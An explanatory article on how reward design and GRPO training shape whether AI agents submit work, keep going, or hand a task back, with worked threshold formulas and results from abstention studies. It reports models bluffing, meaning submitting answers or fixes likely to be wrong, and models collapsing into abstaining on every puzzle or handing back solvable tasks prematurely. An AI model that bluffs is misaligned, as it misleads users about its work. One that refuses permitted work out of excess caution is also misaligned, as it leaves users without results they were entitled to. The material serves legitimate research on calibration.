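# How reward design shapes an agent's choice between continuing a task and handing it back

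## What an agent weighs when it continues or hands a task back

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task over many steps. At any step it can continue, submit its work as finished, or hand the task back, which means stopping without claiming success and returning the task to the person or system that set it. When the task is a question, researchers usually call a hand-back abstention. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The scores therefore strongly influence when the agent hands a task back.

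An agent can hand a task back when continuing would have served the user better (a premature hand-back), or continue when handing it back would have been better (futile persistence). In the second case, the user pays for the extra hours or gets a bad result. A reward that makes hand-backs more attractive reduces futile persistence, but it causes premature hand-backs if the designer makes them too attractive.

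### A bug report with three exits

A coding agent with a bug to fix will serve as the running case. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), which describes a framework for training tool-using agents, sets the task up in a typical way. The agent gets a real bug report on a code repository, and it has to find the faulty code, edit it and make the project's tests pass. Its only tool is a shell, into which it types commands. A run of this task can end in one of these ways:

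- The agent submits a fix, and the tests settle whether the fix is right.
- The agent hands the bug back, perhaps with a note that it could not reproduce the crash.
- The agent does neither, and a limit on time, steps or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) cuts the run off. This is a truncated run.

Some training set-ups give the agent no way to hand a task back. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained a bug-fixing agent that could only submit its work or run into a limit. The agent received a reward of 1 for a fix that passed all the tests and 0 for anything else. Early in training, about 20% of runs hit a limit, often because the agent kept writing and rewriting its own tests. The code left by 24.3% of those runs already fixed the bug, so an agent can keep working too long on a task it has finished, as well as on one it can't solve.

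### How a score becomes a habit

A few terms from reinforcement learning help describe the choice between these exits. The model's *policy* is the probability of each possible next action in each situation. An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the bug report to the exit. A *terminal reward* is a score given only at the end of the episode. The *value* of a given moment is the average reward the policy would collect if it played out the rest of the episode many times from that moment. When a correct fix earns a reward of 1 and every other outcome earns 0, value equals the success probability, *p*, which is the chance that continuing ends in a correct fix. For example, *p* might be 0.4 after the agent reads the report, 0.7 after it reproduces the crash, and 0.1 after its third failed fix.

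Training changes the policy by taking a signal about which outputs were good and shifting the model's parameters to make the good tokens more likely (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). For agents, that signal commonly comes from group-relative training, or GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced GRPO, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) then used it to train reasoning models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as fast becoming the standard for agents, where it compares whole runs.

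The older method, PPO, trains a second network alongside the model to estimate value, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO does without one. It samples several runs of the same task, scores each, subtracts the group's mean score, and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

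In the basic version with a terminal reward, every token in a run receives that run's advantage. A positive advantage makes the whole run more likely, including whatever the agent did at the end, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Each group below contains eight runs on one bug, and two of those runs hand the task back. The reward is 1 for a correct fix, −1 for a wrong fix and 0 for a hand-back.

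| How the run ended | Reward | Advantage on a hard bug (2 right, 4 wrong) | Advantage on an easier bug (4 right, 2 wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fix | 1 | +1.51 | +0.90 |
| Hand-back | 0 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Wrong fix | −1 | −0.90 | −1.51 |

Handing back scores zero in both groups. That is above the hard bug's average of −0.25, so training makes handing back more frequent there, but below the easier bug's average of +0.25, so training makes it rarer there. Over many tasks, this pushes the agent roughly towards whichever choice scores higher in each kind of situation, although GRPO also distorts the comparison in ways that need a separate check.

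This procedure doesn't require the agent to estimate *p* or compare it with a threshold. It only makes the more highly rewarded behaviour more frequent, so the agent may learn a cruder habit than the designer intended. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gives a clear example. In the experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, received a data file whose format it could only guess from the filename. It could test one feature of the format or run its code on a guess, and either action reduced its reward. The relative size of the two reductions varied from task to task, so a sensible agent would sometimes test first and sometimes just try the code.

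After GRPO training, the agent's average reward had risen from 0.229 to 0.259, but it always tested before its first attempt at the code, whatever the prices were. A second agent, trained with estimated odds for each format in its prompt, did vary its behaviour with the prices and reached 0.268. The model seems to have been capable of the arithmetic, since in a simpler puzzle, with the odds in the prompt and no training, it followed the best policy in 94 of 100 cases. This is one small model on an artificial task, and a larger agent might learn more from reward alone. Still, an agent may not learn to weigh its options carefully even when doing so would earn the most reward.

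### The stopping rule

The behaviour that training ought to approach does have an exact description. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, study a model that reasons its way to an answer one token at a time. They add one extra token to its vocabulary, which ends the run immediately and pays a fixed hand-back reward *h* between 0 and 1. A correct answer pays 1 and a wrong one 0. An optimal policy must then satisfy a simple condition at every point: hand back if and only if the expected value of continuing is below *h*. If *h* is 0.3, the coding agent continues at a value of 0.4 and hands back when a third failed fix brings the value down to 0.1. (A penalty for wrong results moves the threshold, by a formula that belongs with the pricing of errors.)

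The value of continuing depends on what the agent will do later, including when it hands back, so changing the stopping rule changes the value the rule is based on. Davidov and colleagues avoid this circularity with a simpler rule, in which the agent stops as soon as the value of the original policy, the one that never hands back, drops below *h*.

Their proof that this helps works backwards from the end of the episode. At the last position, the model can only finish or hand back, and the rule selects whichever is worth more, so it loses nothing. One position earlier, if the value is below *h*, the rule improves on it by substituting *h*. If the value is at least *h*, the model continues as it would have without the rule, and the previous step shows that the rule loses nothing from there on. The same argument applies to each earlier position, back to the start. If the values are known exactly,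 the rule therefore never earns less than always answering or handing back everything at the outset, and it earns strictly more than always answering if the model would stop at any reachable point.

Proving that the simple rule is the best possible one requires much stronger assumptions. The original policy must already be optimal, and training must impose no penalty for drifting away from a reference model. An optimal policy in this set-up reaches the best available answer from wherever it stands, so its value never changes during a run and it learns nothing by waiting. Real agents often do learn by waiting. A coding agent, for example, may not know whether it can fix a bug until it has investigated for a while. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge this "option value of waiting", noting that a single check at a fixed position can do better than their rule if a run's value dips below *h* and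 recovers before the check.

### When a look is worth its price

Option value is the extra value a step has because the agent can base its next choice on the result. Suppose the coding agent can spend one step trying to reproduce the crash, which reduces its reward by 0.05. The crash appears with probability 0.3, which shows that the task is solvable, and a fix then succeeds with probability 0.9. If the crash does not appear, assume that no fix will work. The reward is 1 for a correct fix, -1 for a wrong one, and 0 for handing the task back.

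Submitting blind is a bad bet. The fix is right with chance 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and wrong with chance 0.73, so the expected reward is −0.46. Handing back immediately pays 0, which is better. But the agent can also take the step, go on to a fix if the crash appears, and hand back if it doesn't. Once the crash has appeared, an attempted fix is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The plan as a whole is worth

0.3 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.19

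and this beats both of the others. The chance of ending with a correct fix is still only 0.27. What has changed is that the agent now submits a wrong fix 3% of the time, where blind submission gave 73%.

All of this gain depends on the later hand-back. An agent that pays for the step and then submits regardless expects −0.51, worse than submitting blind. The simple rule goes wrong here for that reason: it looks at the value of a policy that never hands back, finds a negative number, and stops at once, giving up the 0.19. The full condition counts later hand-backs and continues. (The published model has no negative rewards, but adding 1 to every final score here and halving all the amounts, the step's cost included, puts the example on a scale from 0 to 1 without changing which plan wins.)

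In the example, reproducing the crash is worthwhile at any penalty below 0.24. At a penalty of 0.05, it stays worthwhile until the chance of the crash appearing falls to about 6%. A low chance of success alone is therefore a weak reason to hand the task back if an informative step with a small penalty remains. A step that carries a 0.05 penalty and could not change the agent's next move is a loss, even when success is likely.

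This also makes the habit somewhat awkward to train. Seven times out of ten, the agent that takes the step still hands the task back and scores −0.05, which is worse than if it had quit at once. The advantage of looking shows only in the average over many bugs.

### Estimating the chance of success

Applying the rule requires estimating the value of continuing, and the evidence is mixed on how well anyone can do that. Davidov and colleagues left finished models unchanged and trained a probe, a very small network that reads the model's internal state at each token and predicts how likely the final answer is to be right. The run stops when the prediction falls below a threshold. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition-level problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 43% correctly when it attempted all of them. When the threshold was set so that it abstained on 90% of problems, it got 91% of the rest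 right, compared with 75% for the best baseline, which checked once at a fixed position. For Phi-3, a weaker model that got 16% right when it attempted everything, the corresponding figures were 64% and 34%.

Those are good results for sorting likely successes from likely failures, but answering only one problem in ten is an extreme setting. If a hand-back is worth *h*, the average reward at that setting is 0.9*h* + 0.1 × 0.91. Always answering earns an average reward of 0.43, so the selective setting does better only if *h* is above roughly 0.38. The experiment shows that the models' internal states carry the information a good stopping rule needs, but not whether a reward can train a model to act on that information itself.

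Failure seems harder to predict in coding agents, at least from the outside. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on finished bug-fixing runs, labelled by whether the fix passed. The resulting monitor checks an agent's three most recent actions and their results at the fifth tool step and every third step after that, and ends the run if failure looks likely enough. Given a moment from a failing run and one from a successful run at a similar cost, it identifies the failing one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

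With a signal that weak, the monitor had to stop runs sparingly. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, it stopped 6 of 119 failing runs by the agent GPT-5.6 Luna and 3 of 306 successful ones, and the cost per solved bug fell by 4.5%. Claude Opus 5 predicted better, reaching 75% on the same measure when reading a different agent's runs, but its fees raised the cost per solved bug by about a third.

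On part of SWE-bench Pro, a costlier benchmark, the small monitor cut Luna's cost per solved bug by 24%. But along with failing runs, it stopped about 40 of the 144 that would have succeeded. A user who badly wanted those 40 fixes would call the stops premature hand-backs, and cost per solved bug doesn't account for how much the user valued the fixes.

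## Setting the score for a hand-back against the score for a wrong result

Whether an agent submits a result or hands the task back depends on the scores for a correct result, a wrong result and a hand-back. If a correct result always scores 1, the designer only has to set the error penalty λ and the hand-back reward *h*.

### Why the usual scheme pays for bluffs

The most common scheme gives 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Submitting then scores *p* on average and handing back scores 0, so submitting is better whenever *p* is above zero. If the coding agent's *p* has fallen to 0.1 after its third failed fix, it expects 0.1 from submitting the least bad of its fixes and 0 from handing the bug back. Submitting would still be better if *p* were one in a thousand. Under this reward, the agent's best option is therefore to bluff by submitting work it has reason to think is broken.

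Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that, on any question marked simply right or wrong, some answer always has a higher expected score than "I don't know". At least one answer would earn the mark, so even a very unsure test-taker must give some answer a positive chance of being right. That answer has a positive expected score, while "I don't know" scores zero.

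Group-relative training steadily discourages hand-backs if they score 0 and 0 is the lowest possible score. A hand-back can then never beat its group's average, so its advantage is zero when every run in the group failed and negative when any run succeeded. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in question answering, where the abstention rate of Llama3.1-8B, a small open model, soon fell to nearly zero under a right-or-wrong reward.

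Most public benchmarks use the same marking. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier paper by Kalai's group, found it in nine of ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench. Such marking can favour a model that guesses more often. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets over three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

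### Where the threshold falls

Suppose a wrong fix costs λ and a hand-back earns *h*. Submitting is then worth

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × λ = *p*(1 + λ) − λ

and this is more than *h* when

*p* > (*h* + λ) / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the hand-back threshold. When a hand-back earns nothing, it reduces to λ/(1 + λ).

| Error penalty λ | Threshold if *h* = 0 | Threshold if *h* = 0.3 | Expected reward for submitting at *p* = 0.4 |
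|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.825 | −1.40 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.93 | −5.00 |

A penalty of 0.25 for a wrong answer gives a blind guess among five options an expected score of zero. If the hand-back score *h* is zero, a fix with a 0.7 chance of being right is worth submitting at a penalty of 1 but not at 3.

Compared with success, handing back loses 1 − *h* and a wrong result loses 1 + λ. The agent should hand back when its chance of being wrong exceeds the ratio of these losses, (1 − *h*)/(1 + λ), which is one in four for λ = 3 and *h* = 0. A sensible *h* lies between −λ and 1, because at −λ handing back is never better than submitting, even when the fix is sure to fail, and at 1 it is at least as good as submitting even when success is certain.

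For an agent that works in steps, the formula compares only submitting with handing back, so it applies once further investigation is no longer worth the effort. In the earlier example, trying to reproduce the crash was worthwhile even though the chance of a correct fix was well below the threshold of 0.5. Penalties for effort also shift the threshold. The formula also assumes that the agent judges *p* correctly. At λ = 3, an agent that believes its fix has a 0.8 chance of being correct expects to gain 0.2 by submitting. If the true chance is 0.6, it loses 0.6 on average.

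### Penalties and hand-back rewards are the same scheme, up to a point

A designer who dislikes negative scores can get the same threshold by giving hand-backs a positive score. If the rewards are 1 for a correct result, 0 for a hand-back and −λ for a wrong result, adding λ to each and dividing by 1 + λ gives 1, λ/(1 + λ) and 0. With λ = 3, (1, 0, −3) becomes (1, 0.75, 0). Adding a constant and dividing by a positive number never changes which option has the higher average reward, so the threshold stays at 0.75. Under standard GRPO, each run's advantage is also the same in both versions.

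The two versions stop being equivalent if another outcome has its own score and the designer forgets to convert it. For example, a timeout might score 0 in both versions, with the coding agent at *p* = 0.1 and λ = 3. Under (1, 0, −3), submitting is worth −2.6, while handing back and timing out are both worth 0, so the reward gives the agent no reason to tell the user it's stuck rather than let the time run out. Under (1, 0.75, 0), handing back is worth 0.75, submitting 0.1 and a timeout 0. Handing back is now clearly the best option, but an agent that doesn't consider it will prefer submitting a result that's probably wrong to timing out, whereas under the penalty version it would prefer to time out. To keep the two versions equivalent, the designer would have to score a timeout at 0.75 in the second.

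Charges also need to be converted. A charge of 0.05 per step on the penalty scale becomes 0.0125 on the other, so a designer who leaves it at 0.05 quadruples the charge relative to the other scores.

### From character readers to exam rubrics

The underlying decision rule predates language models. Chow (1957), working on machines that read characters, gave separate weights to errors, correct recognitions and rejections, in which the machine declines to name the character. Chow's later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), described the best possible rejection rule and related the error rate to the rejection rate. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* sets out a version in which the system rejects when the expected penalty for predicting exceeds the fixed penalty for rejecting. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.25 for a rejection, the system should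 reject whenever its chance of error is above 0.25, which means whenever its confidence is below the same 0.75 threshold as before.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* adds the idea of telling the model the scoring rule. A test would state a confidence target *t* next to each question and give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for an error. This is the threshold formula solved for λ, so a target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 and a target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) There is a precedent in human exams, since India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT deducted marks for wrong answers and told candidates so.

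The argument for stating the target is that models can't be compared fairly when it is hidden. A high target favors models that abstain often, while a low one favors models that rarely abstain, and no model is told which applies. If the test states the target, *t*, the best policy is always to answer when the chance of being right is above *t* and abstain otherwise. The paper's term for this is behavioral calibration. An evaluator can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates at several targets, without asking the model for a numerical confidence.

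### Threatening a penalty in the prompt

Training models to follow such a rule would be unnecessary if they could follow it on request. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested this on 11 leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", with a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. With a 100-point penalty, answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only if the answer is more than 99% likely to be right.

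Stating a penalty for wrong answers mostly did not make the models abstain more. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, abstention stayed near zero at every penalty. On the 1,273 medical exam questions of MedQA, no model abstained, although the models got between 6% and 36% of them wrong. In one maths transcript, DeepSeek-V3's output described the question as ambiguous and "I don't know" as the safest reply given a penalty of 5, but then gave a wrong number. Only GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, showed a clear increase in abstention for some models. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of those questions with no stated penalty and on 20.8% at a penalty of 100.

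Newer models do better, though they still answer too often. Kalai and colleagues gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with instructions equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative average scores, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. SimpleQA is also much harder than school maths, and the GPQA results suggest that hard questions alone increase abstention, so some of the change may come from the harder questions rather than the newer models.

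The same experiment shows how the choice of score can hide an improvement. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, with no scoring rule in the prompt, this cut accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised the score with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers from 0.05 to 0.28.

### Training with the penalty

In all the training experiments that follow, the model reasons and then either gives a single answer or abstains. None of the experiments trained an agent that works through a task with tools. The threshold formula also applies to an agent's last decision before submitting, but the measured rates may not. An agent's *p* changes as it works, and a late hand-back has already used up some of the user's time.

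Mohamadi and colleagues call their method Reinforced Hesitation. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Every copy was allowed to say "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer earned −λ, with λ set to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20.

With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of λ = 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2% during training. At λ = 1, the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. Of the puzzles it answered, it got 95% right, compared with 84% for the copy trained without a penalty. At λ = 10, it got more than 99% of its answers right, though at one point it abstained on about 90% of puzzles before settling near 40%. At λ = 20, it abstained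 on every puzzle. The training algorithm can contribute to this kind of collapse.

Some of this caution was probably excessive even under the scoring rule. When the researchers took the λ = 1 model and asked again each time it abstained, up to 64 attempts, correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% of all puzzles and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. Roughly four in five of the answers that replaced abstentions were therefore correct, while a penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Trying again isn't the same as forcing an answer out of the original attempt, and 64 attempts take a lot of computing, but many of these hand-backs look premature. The length limit may have contributed, because a response that ran past 4,096 tokens scored −1.5λ, worse than a wrong answer, and "I don't know" was a quick way to avoid that.

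Wei and colleagues used a penalty of 1 on factual questions. They trained Llama3.1-8B on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, and supplied retrieved documents with each question. Before training, the model got 48.8% of questions right and 43.5% wrong. Training with a right-or-wrong reward raised correct answers to 60.3% but left 39.5% wrong, with almost no abstention. With the three-way reward, the model got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Its accuracy was 3.7 points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward, but it made about half as many errors. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered nearly all of them incorrectly.

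### Adjusting the hand-back reward

A designer can also keep the penalty at 1 and vary *h*. Wei and colleagues did this with Llama. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) did it with two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. Both were trained on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical questions, with "I don't know" added as a fifth choice. The threshold column below comes from the formula, with λ = 1.

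| Model and test | *h* | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, CRAG | −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| | 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| | 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B, MedMCQA | −0.5 | 0.25 | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| | −0.25 | 0.375 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| | 0 | 0.50 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| | 0.3 | 0.65 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |
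| Granite-3.3-2B, MedMCQA | −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| | −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| | 0 | 0.50 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% |
| | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The results change in the direction the formula predicts, and some match it more closely. A blind guess among four options is worth 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so at *h* = −0.5 abstaining never beats answering, and both medical models stopped abstaining. For Llama, raising *h* from 0 to 0.5 added 9.7 points of abstention and removed 6.1 points of correct answers. Llama would therefore have answered about 63% of the newly declined questions correctly, which is between the old threshold of 50% and the new one of 75%. This comparison is rough because the models were trained separately.

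Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining strikes the best balance. However, they measure this by subtracting the share of wrong answers from the share of correct ones, which is the same scoring rule used to train the neutral model. If a user values an abstention at half a correct answer, the figures in the table work out to 51.6 points for the model trained at *h* = 0.5 and 49.2 for the neutral one.

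Granite's results show how sharply a model can respond to *h*. It gets a little under half of the medical questions right when it answers them all, so a threshold near 0.5 probably falls in the middle of its range, where a small change in *h* moves many questions across the threshold. Jha and colleagues recommend moderate values, from about −0.25 to 0.3, but Granite had already stopped answering entirely at 0.3, so a designer probably can't copy *h* from one model to another. They tested on only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

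Setting the right score for abstaining also has no effect if the model never tries abstaining. On open-ended maths problems, Granite said "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before training. Reinforcement learning at *h* = −0.25 left the rate at zero, because the sampled groups contained almost no abstentions to reinforce. To get around this, Jha and colleagues first trained the model to imitate examples in which 30% of the answers, chosen at random, were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning at *h* = −0.5, this version abstained on 39% of the problems. It got 26% wrong, compared with 34% for the version without the imitation stage, but its correct answers fell from 66% to 35%. Even if abstentions score zero, this lowers the total score unless the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 3.9 times the reward for a correct one.

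### One penalty for many users

The main objection to this is that no single λ suits every user. Kalai and colleagues themselves note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than getting an elevator's capacity limit wrong. Similarly, a wrong fix in a weekend project wastes a few minutes of its owner's time, while one in a payment system could do harm that far outweighs the value of a hundred correct fixes.

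The puzzle experiments show how far a model's score can fall when the penalty for a wrong answer in use differs from the one in training. Mohamadi and colleagues scored each trained model under every penalty. The model trained with no penalty averaged 0.837 per puzzle when errors carried no penalty and −2.36 when the penalty was 20. The model trained at a penalty of λ = 5 averaged 0.659 and 0.547 in the same two tests. From these figures, the two would tie at a penalty of about 1.15. If the user's penalty is lower than that, the model trained at λ = 5 hands back too many puzzles, and if it is higher, the model trained with no penalty answers too many that it should hand back.

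One reply is that leaving out the penalty is still a choice, because it sets λ to zero for everybody. That suits only users for whom a wrong result is no worse than a hand-back. Kalai and colleagues say a fixed penalty of 1 is arguably better than zero, though not right everywhere. The argument seems strong for a coding agent, since somebody usually has to find and undo a bad fix.

Another option is to train several models and route tasks between them. Mohamadi and colleagues sent each puzzle to the λ = 10 model first and, after each abstention, passed it to a model that abstained less often, ending with the λ = 0 model. This chain got 88.1% of puzzles right, with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle. It got 11.5% wrong because the λ = 0 model answered the puzzles the others had abstained on. A user for whom wrong answers do more harm could end the chain earlier and take back the remaining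 puzzles.

The most flexible approach is to state the penalty with each task, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes for tests, and to train one model across many penalties. The paper suggests adding confidence targets to SWE-bench, which would bring in multi-step work, but its analysis concerns single answers. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold, so a developer would have to infer one from the context or set a default. Training on varied penalties may not be enough either, because the agent in Ding and colleagues' file-format experiment still learned a single habit.

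## Checking what the training algorithm does to the intended threshold

The threshold formula describes the choice that earns the most reward on average. Training compares a few runs at a time and reinforces the better ones, without ever computing that average. The way it scales these comparisons can move the threshold far from where the designer set it. The best evidence on this comes from search agents, which answer a question by looking up passages over several steps.

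### Search agents that stop handing questions back

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested search agents on questions that take several searches to answer. Each agent could search 21 million Wikipedia passages up to four times, and its prompt allowed it to abstain. The researchers knew which passage stated each answer, so they could also build a version of the collection in which the right response was to abstain. They removed that passage, then kept searching for and removing others that gave the answer away until they found no more.

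Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these deleted-evidence questions. Yang and colleagues then trained it with the usual reward, 1 for an answer that matches the reference and 0 for anything else. In three runs, the abstention rate fell to between 3% and 14% within 100 training steps, as the formula predicts for λ = 0.

The untrained model's original 47% abstention rate did not show good judgement either. All the models in this test abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often without the evidence than with it, so the untrained model was also handing back roughly 40% of the questions whose answers it could have looked up. A designer wants an error penalty that preserves the useful hand-backs but not the unnecessary ones.

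### Groups in which every run fails

Yang and colleagues tried a penalty of λ = 0.1, which puts the threshold at 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. An agent that followed this threshold would hand back only questions it had almost no chance of answering correctly. But under standard GRPO, the agent was abstaining on 61–79% of the answerable questions within 50 training steps.

They trace this to GRPO's last operation, dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that none of the *G* runs in a group gives a correct answer. Of these, *k* hand back and score 0, and the other *G* − *k* are wrong and score −λ. The proof takes a few lines:

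- The group's mean is −λ(*G* − *k*)/*G*.
- A hand-back is therefore λ(*G* − *k*)/*G* above the mean, and a wrong answer is λ*k*/*G* below it.
- Averaging the squares of these distances over the group gives λ²*k*(*G* − *k*)/*G*², so the standard deviation is λ√(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*.
- Dividing gives each hand-back an advantage of +√((*G* − *k*)/*k*) and each wrong answer −√(*k*/(*G* − *k*)).

Every distance and the standard deviation contain one factor of λ, so λ cancels when one is divided by the other. If the coding agent makes eight attempts at a bug, hands back two and gets six wrong, each hand-back has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong fix −0.58. These advantages are the same whether the penalty is 0.001 or 100. With no penalty, all eight rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing from the group, but even a tiny penalty produces a full-sized push towards handing back.

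One success brings λ back into the calculation. The group below has one correct fix, two hand-backs and five wrong fixes.

| How the run ended | Advantage at λ = 0.1 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fix | +2.63 | +2.12 |
| Hand-back | −0.18 | +0.71 |
| Wrong fix | −0.46 | −0.71 |

At λ = 0.1 the group's mean reward is slightly above zero, so training discourages the hand-backs, while at λ = 1 the mean is −0.5 and training encourages them. The mean changes sign at λ = 0.2, as it should, because that penalty sets the threshold at a success rate of 1/6 and one of the group's six attempts succeeded.

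The division distorts how much each group counts, though it doesn't reverse which way any single group pushes the agent. At λ = 0.1, a failed group should count for little because the designer set a small penalty for failure. With the division, it pushes the agent towards handing back about ten times as hard as the group with one success pushes it away from handing back.

### How far the threshold moves

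Suppose that *p* is 0.15 and λ is 0.1. Submitting is worth 0.15 × 1.1 − 0.1 = 0.065 and handing back is worth 0, so the agent should submit. If it hands back two runs in a group of eight, the other six will all fail 38% of the time. When the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, the advantage of a hand-back averages +0.47 over all possible results of the six attempts, and training makes hand-backs more common. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the average is −0.05 and training makes hand-backs rarer, as intended.

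Repeating the calculation for other success probabilities gives the value of *p* at which the push changes direction. The table shows this value for groups of eight with dividing. Without dividing, the push always changes direction at the intended threshold.

| Error penalty λ | Intended threshold | Threshold if 2 of 8 runs hand back | Threshold if 7 of 8 runs hand back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
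| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The last column illustrates a result that Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. If only one run in a group of eight answers, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that run an advantage of +√7 when it is right and −√7 when it is wrong, whatever the penalty. On average, this favours answering whenever *p* is above one half, so the algorithm in effect replaces the designer's penalty with a penalty of 1.

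The direction of the error therefore depends on λ. When the penalty is low, the agent hands tasks back too early, even though a low penalty is meant to keep it working. A high penalty is meant to make the agent cautious, but it still bluffs. For example, at λ = 9, a coding agent that rarely submits learns to submit fixes with a 60% chance of being right, although they lose 3 points each on average.

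At λ = 1, the rewards for right and wrong results are equally far from the hand-back's reward of zero, and the threshold stays at one half. Che and colleagues give this as part of the reason why Wei and colleagues' question-answering experiment, which used a penalty of 1, cut errors without a collapse. Success at λ = 1 therefore gives little assurance that the same scheme will work at λ = 0.1 or λ = 9.

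### Subtracting the mean without dividing

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the subtraction and drop the division. This variant is already known as Dr. GRPO, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the division as the step that changes what GRPO optimizes. Without the division, a hand-back in the eight-run group with no success has an advantage of 0.75λ, which is 0.075 at λ = 0.1 and 0.75 at λ = 1.

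With this change, λ worked as a control again. In runs with penalties of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, abstention on deleted-evidence questions rose from 31.3% to 40.6%, 42.2% and 44.9%, while accuracy on the ordinary questions fell from 24.7% to 20.9%. (Even the run with no penalty abstained fairly often, because the training mix included deleted-evidence questions on which abstaining earned 1.)

The finished system also had a warm start, in which the model first imitated worked examples, and a bonus for finding evidence. The collapse was gone, and over seven standard question sets, 47.1% of the system's answers were right, compared with 37.2% for the model trained on matching alone. But the Qwen2.5-7B version abstained on 37.6% of the deleted-evidence questions and 27.8% of the intact ones, a gap of only about 10 points. A version built on Llama-3.1-8B separated the two much better, at 52.5% and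 25.0%. Removing the division makes the reward match the intended threshold, but the agent still has to learn which questions fall below it.

One argument for keeping the division is that it gives extra weight to groups whose rewards differ only slightly. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), this helps if the small differences are reliable and hurts if they are mostly noise. A small error penalty fits neither case well, because the difference between 0 and −0.1 is reliable but the designer made it small on purpose.

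The distortion also occurs outside hand-backs. *AlphaBet* (2026) reports experiments on agents that forecast events and earn more reward for accurate probabilities. Agents trained with and without the division picked the most likely outcome about equally well, but the division made their stated probabilities worse, and in particular too extreme.

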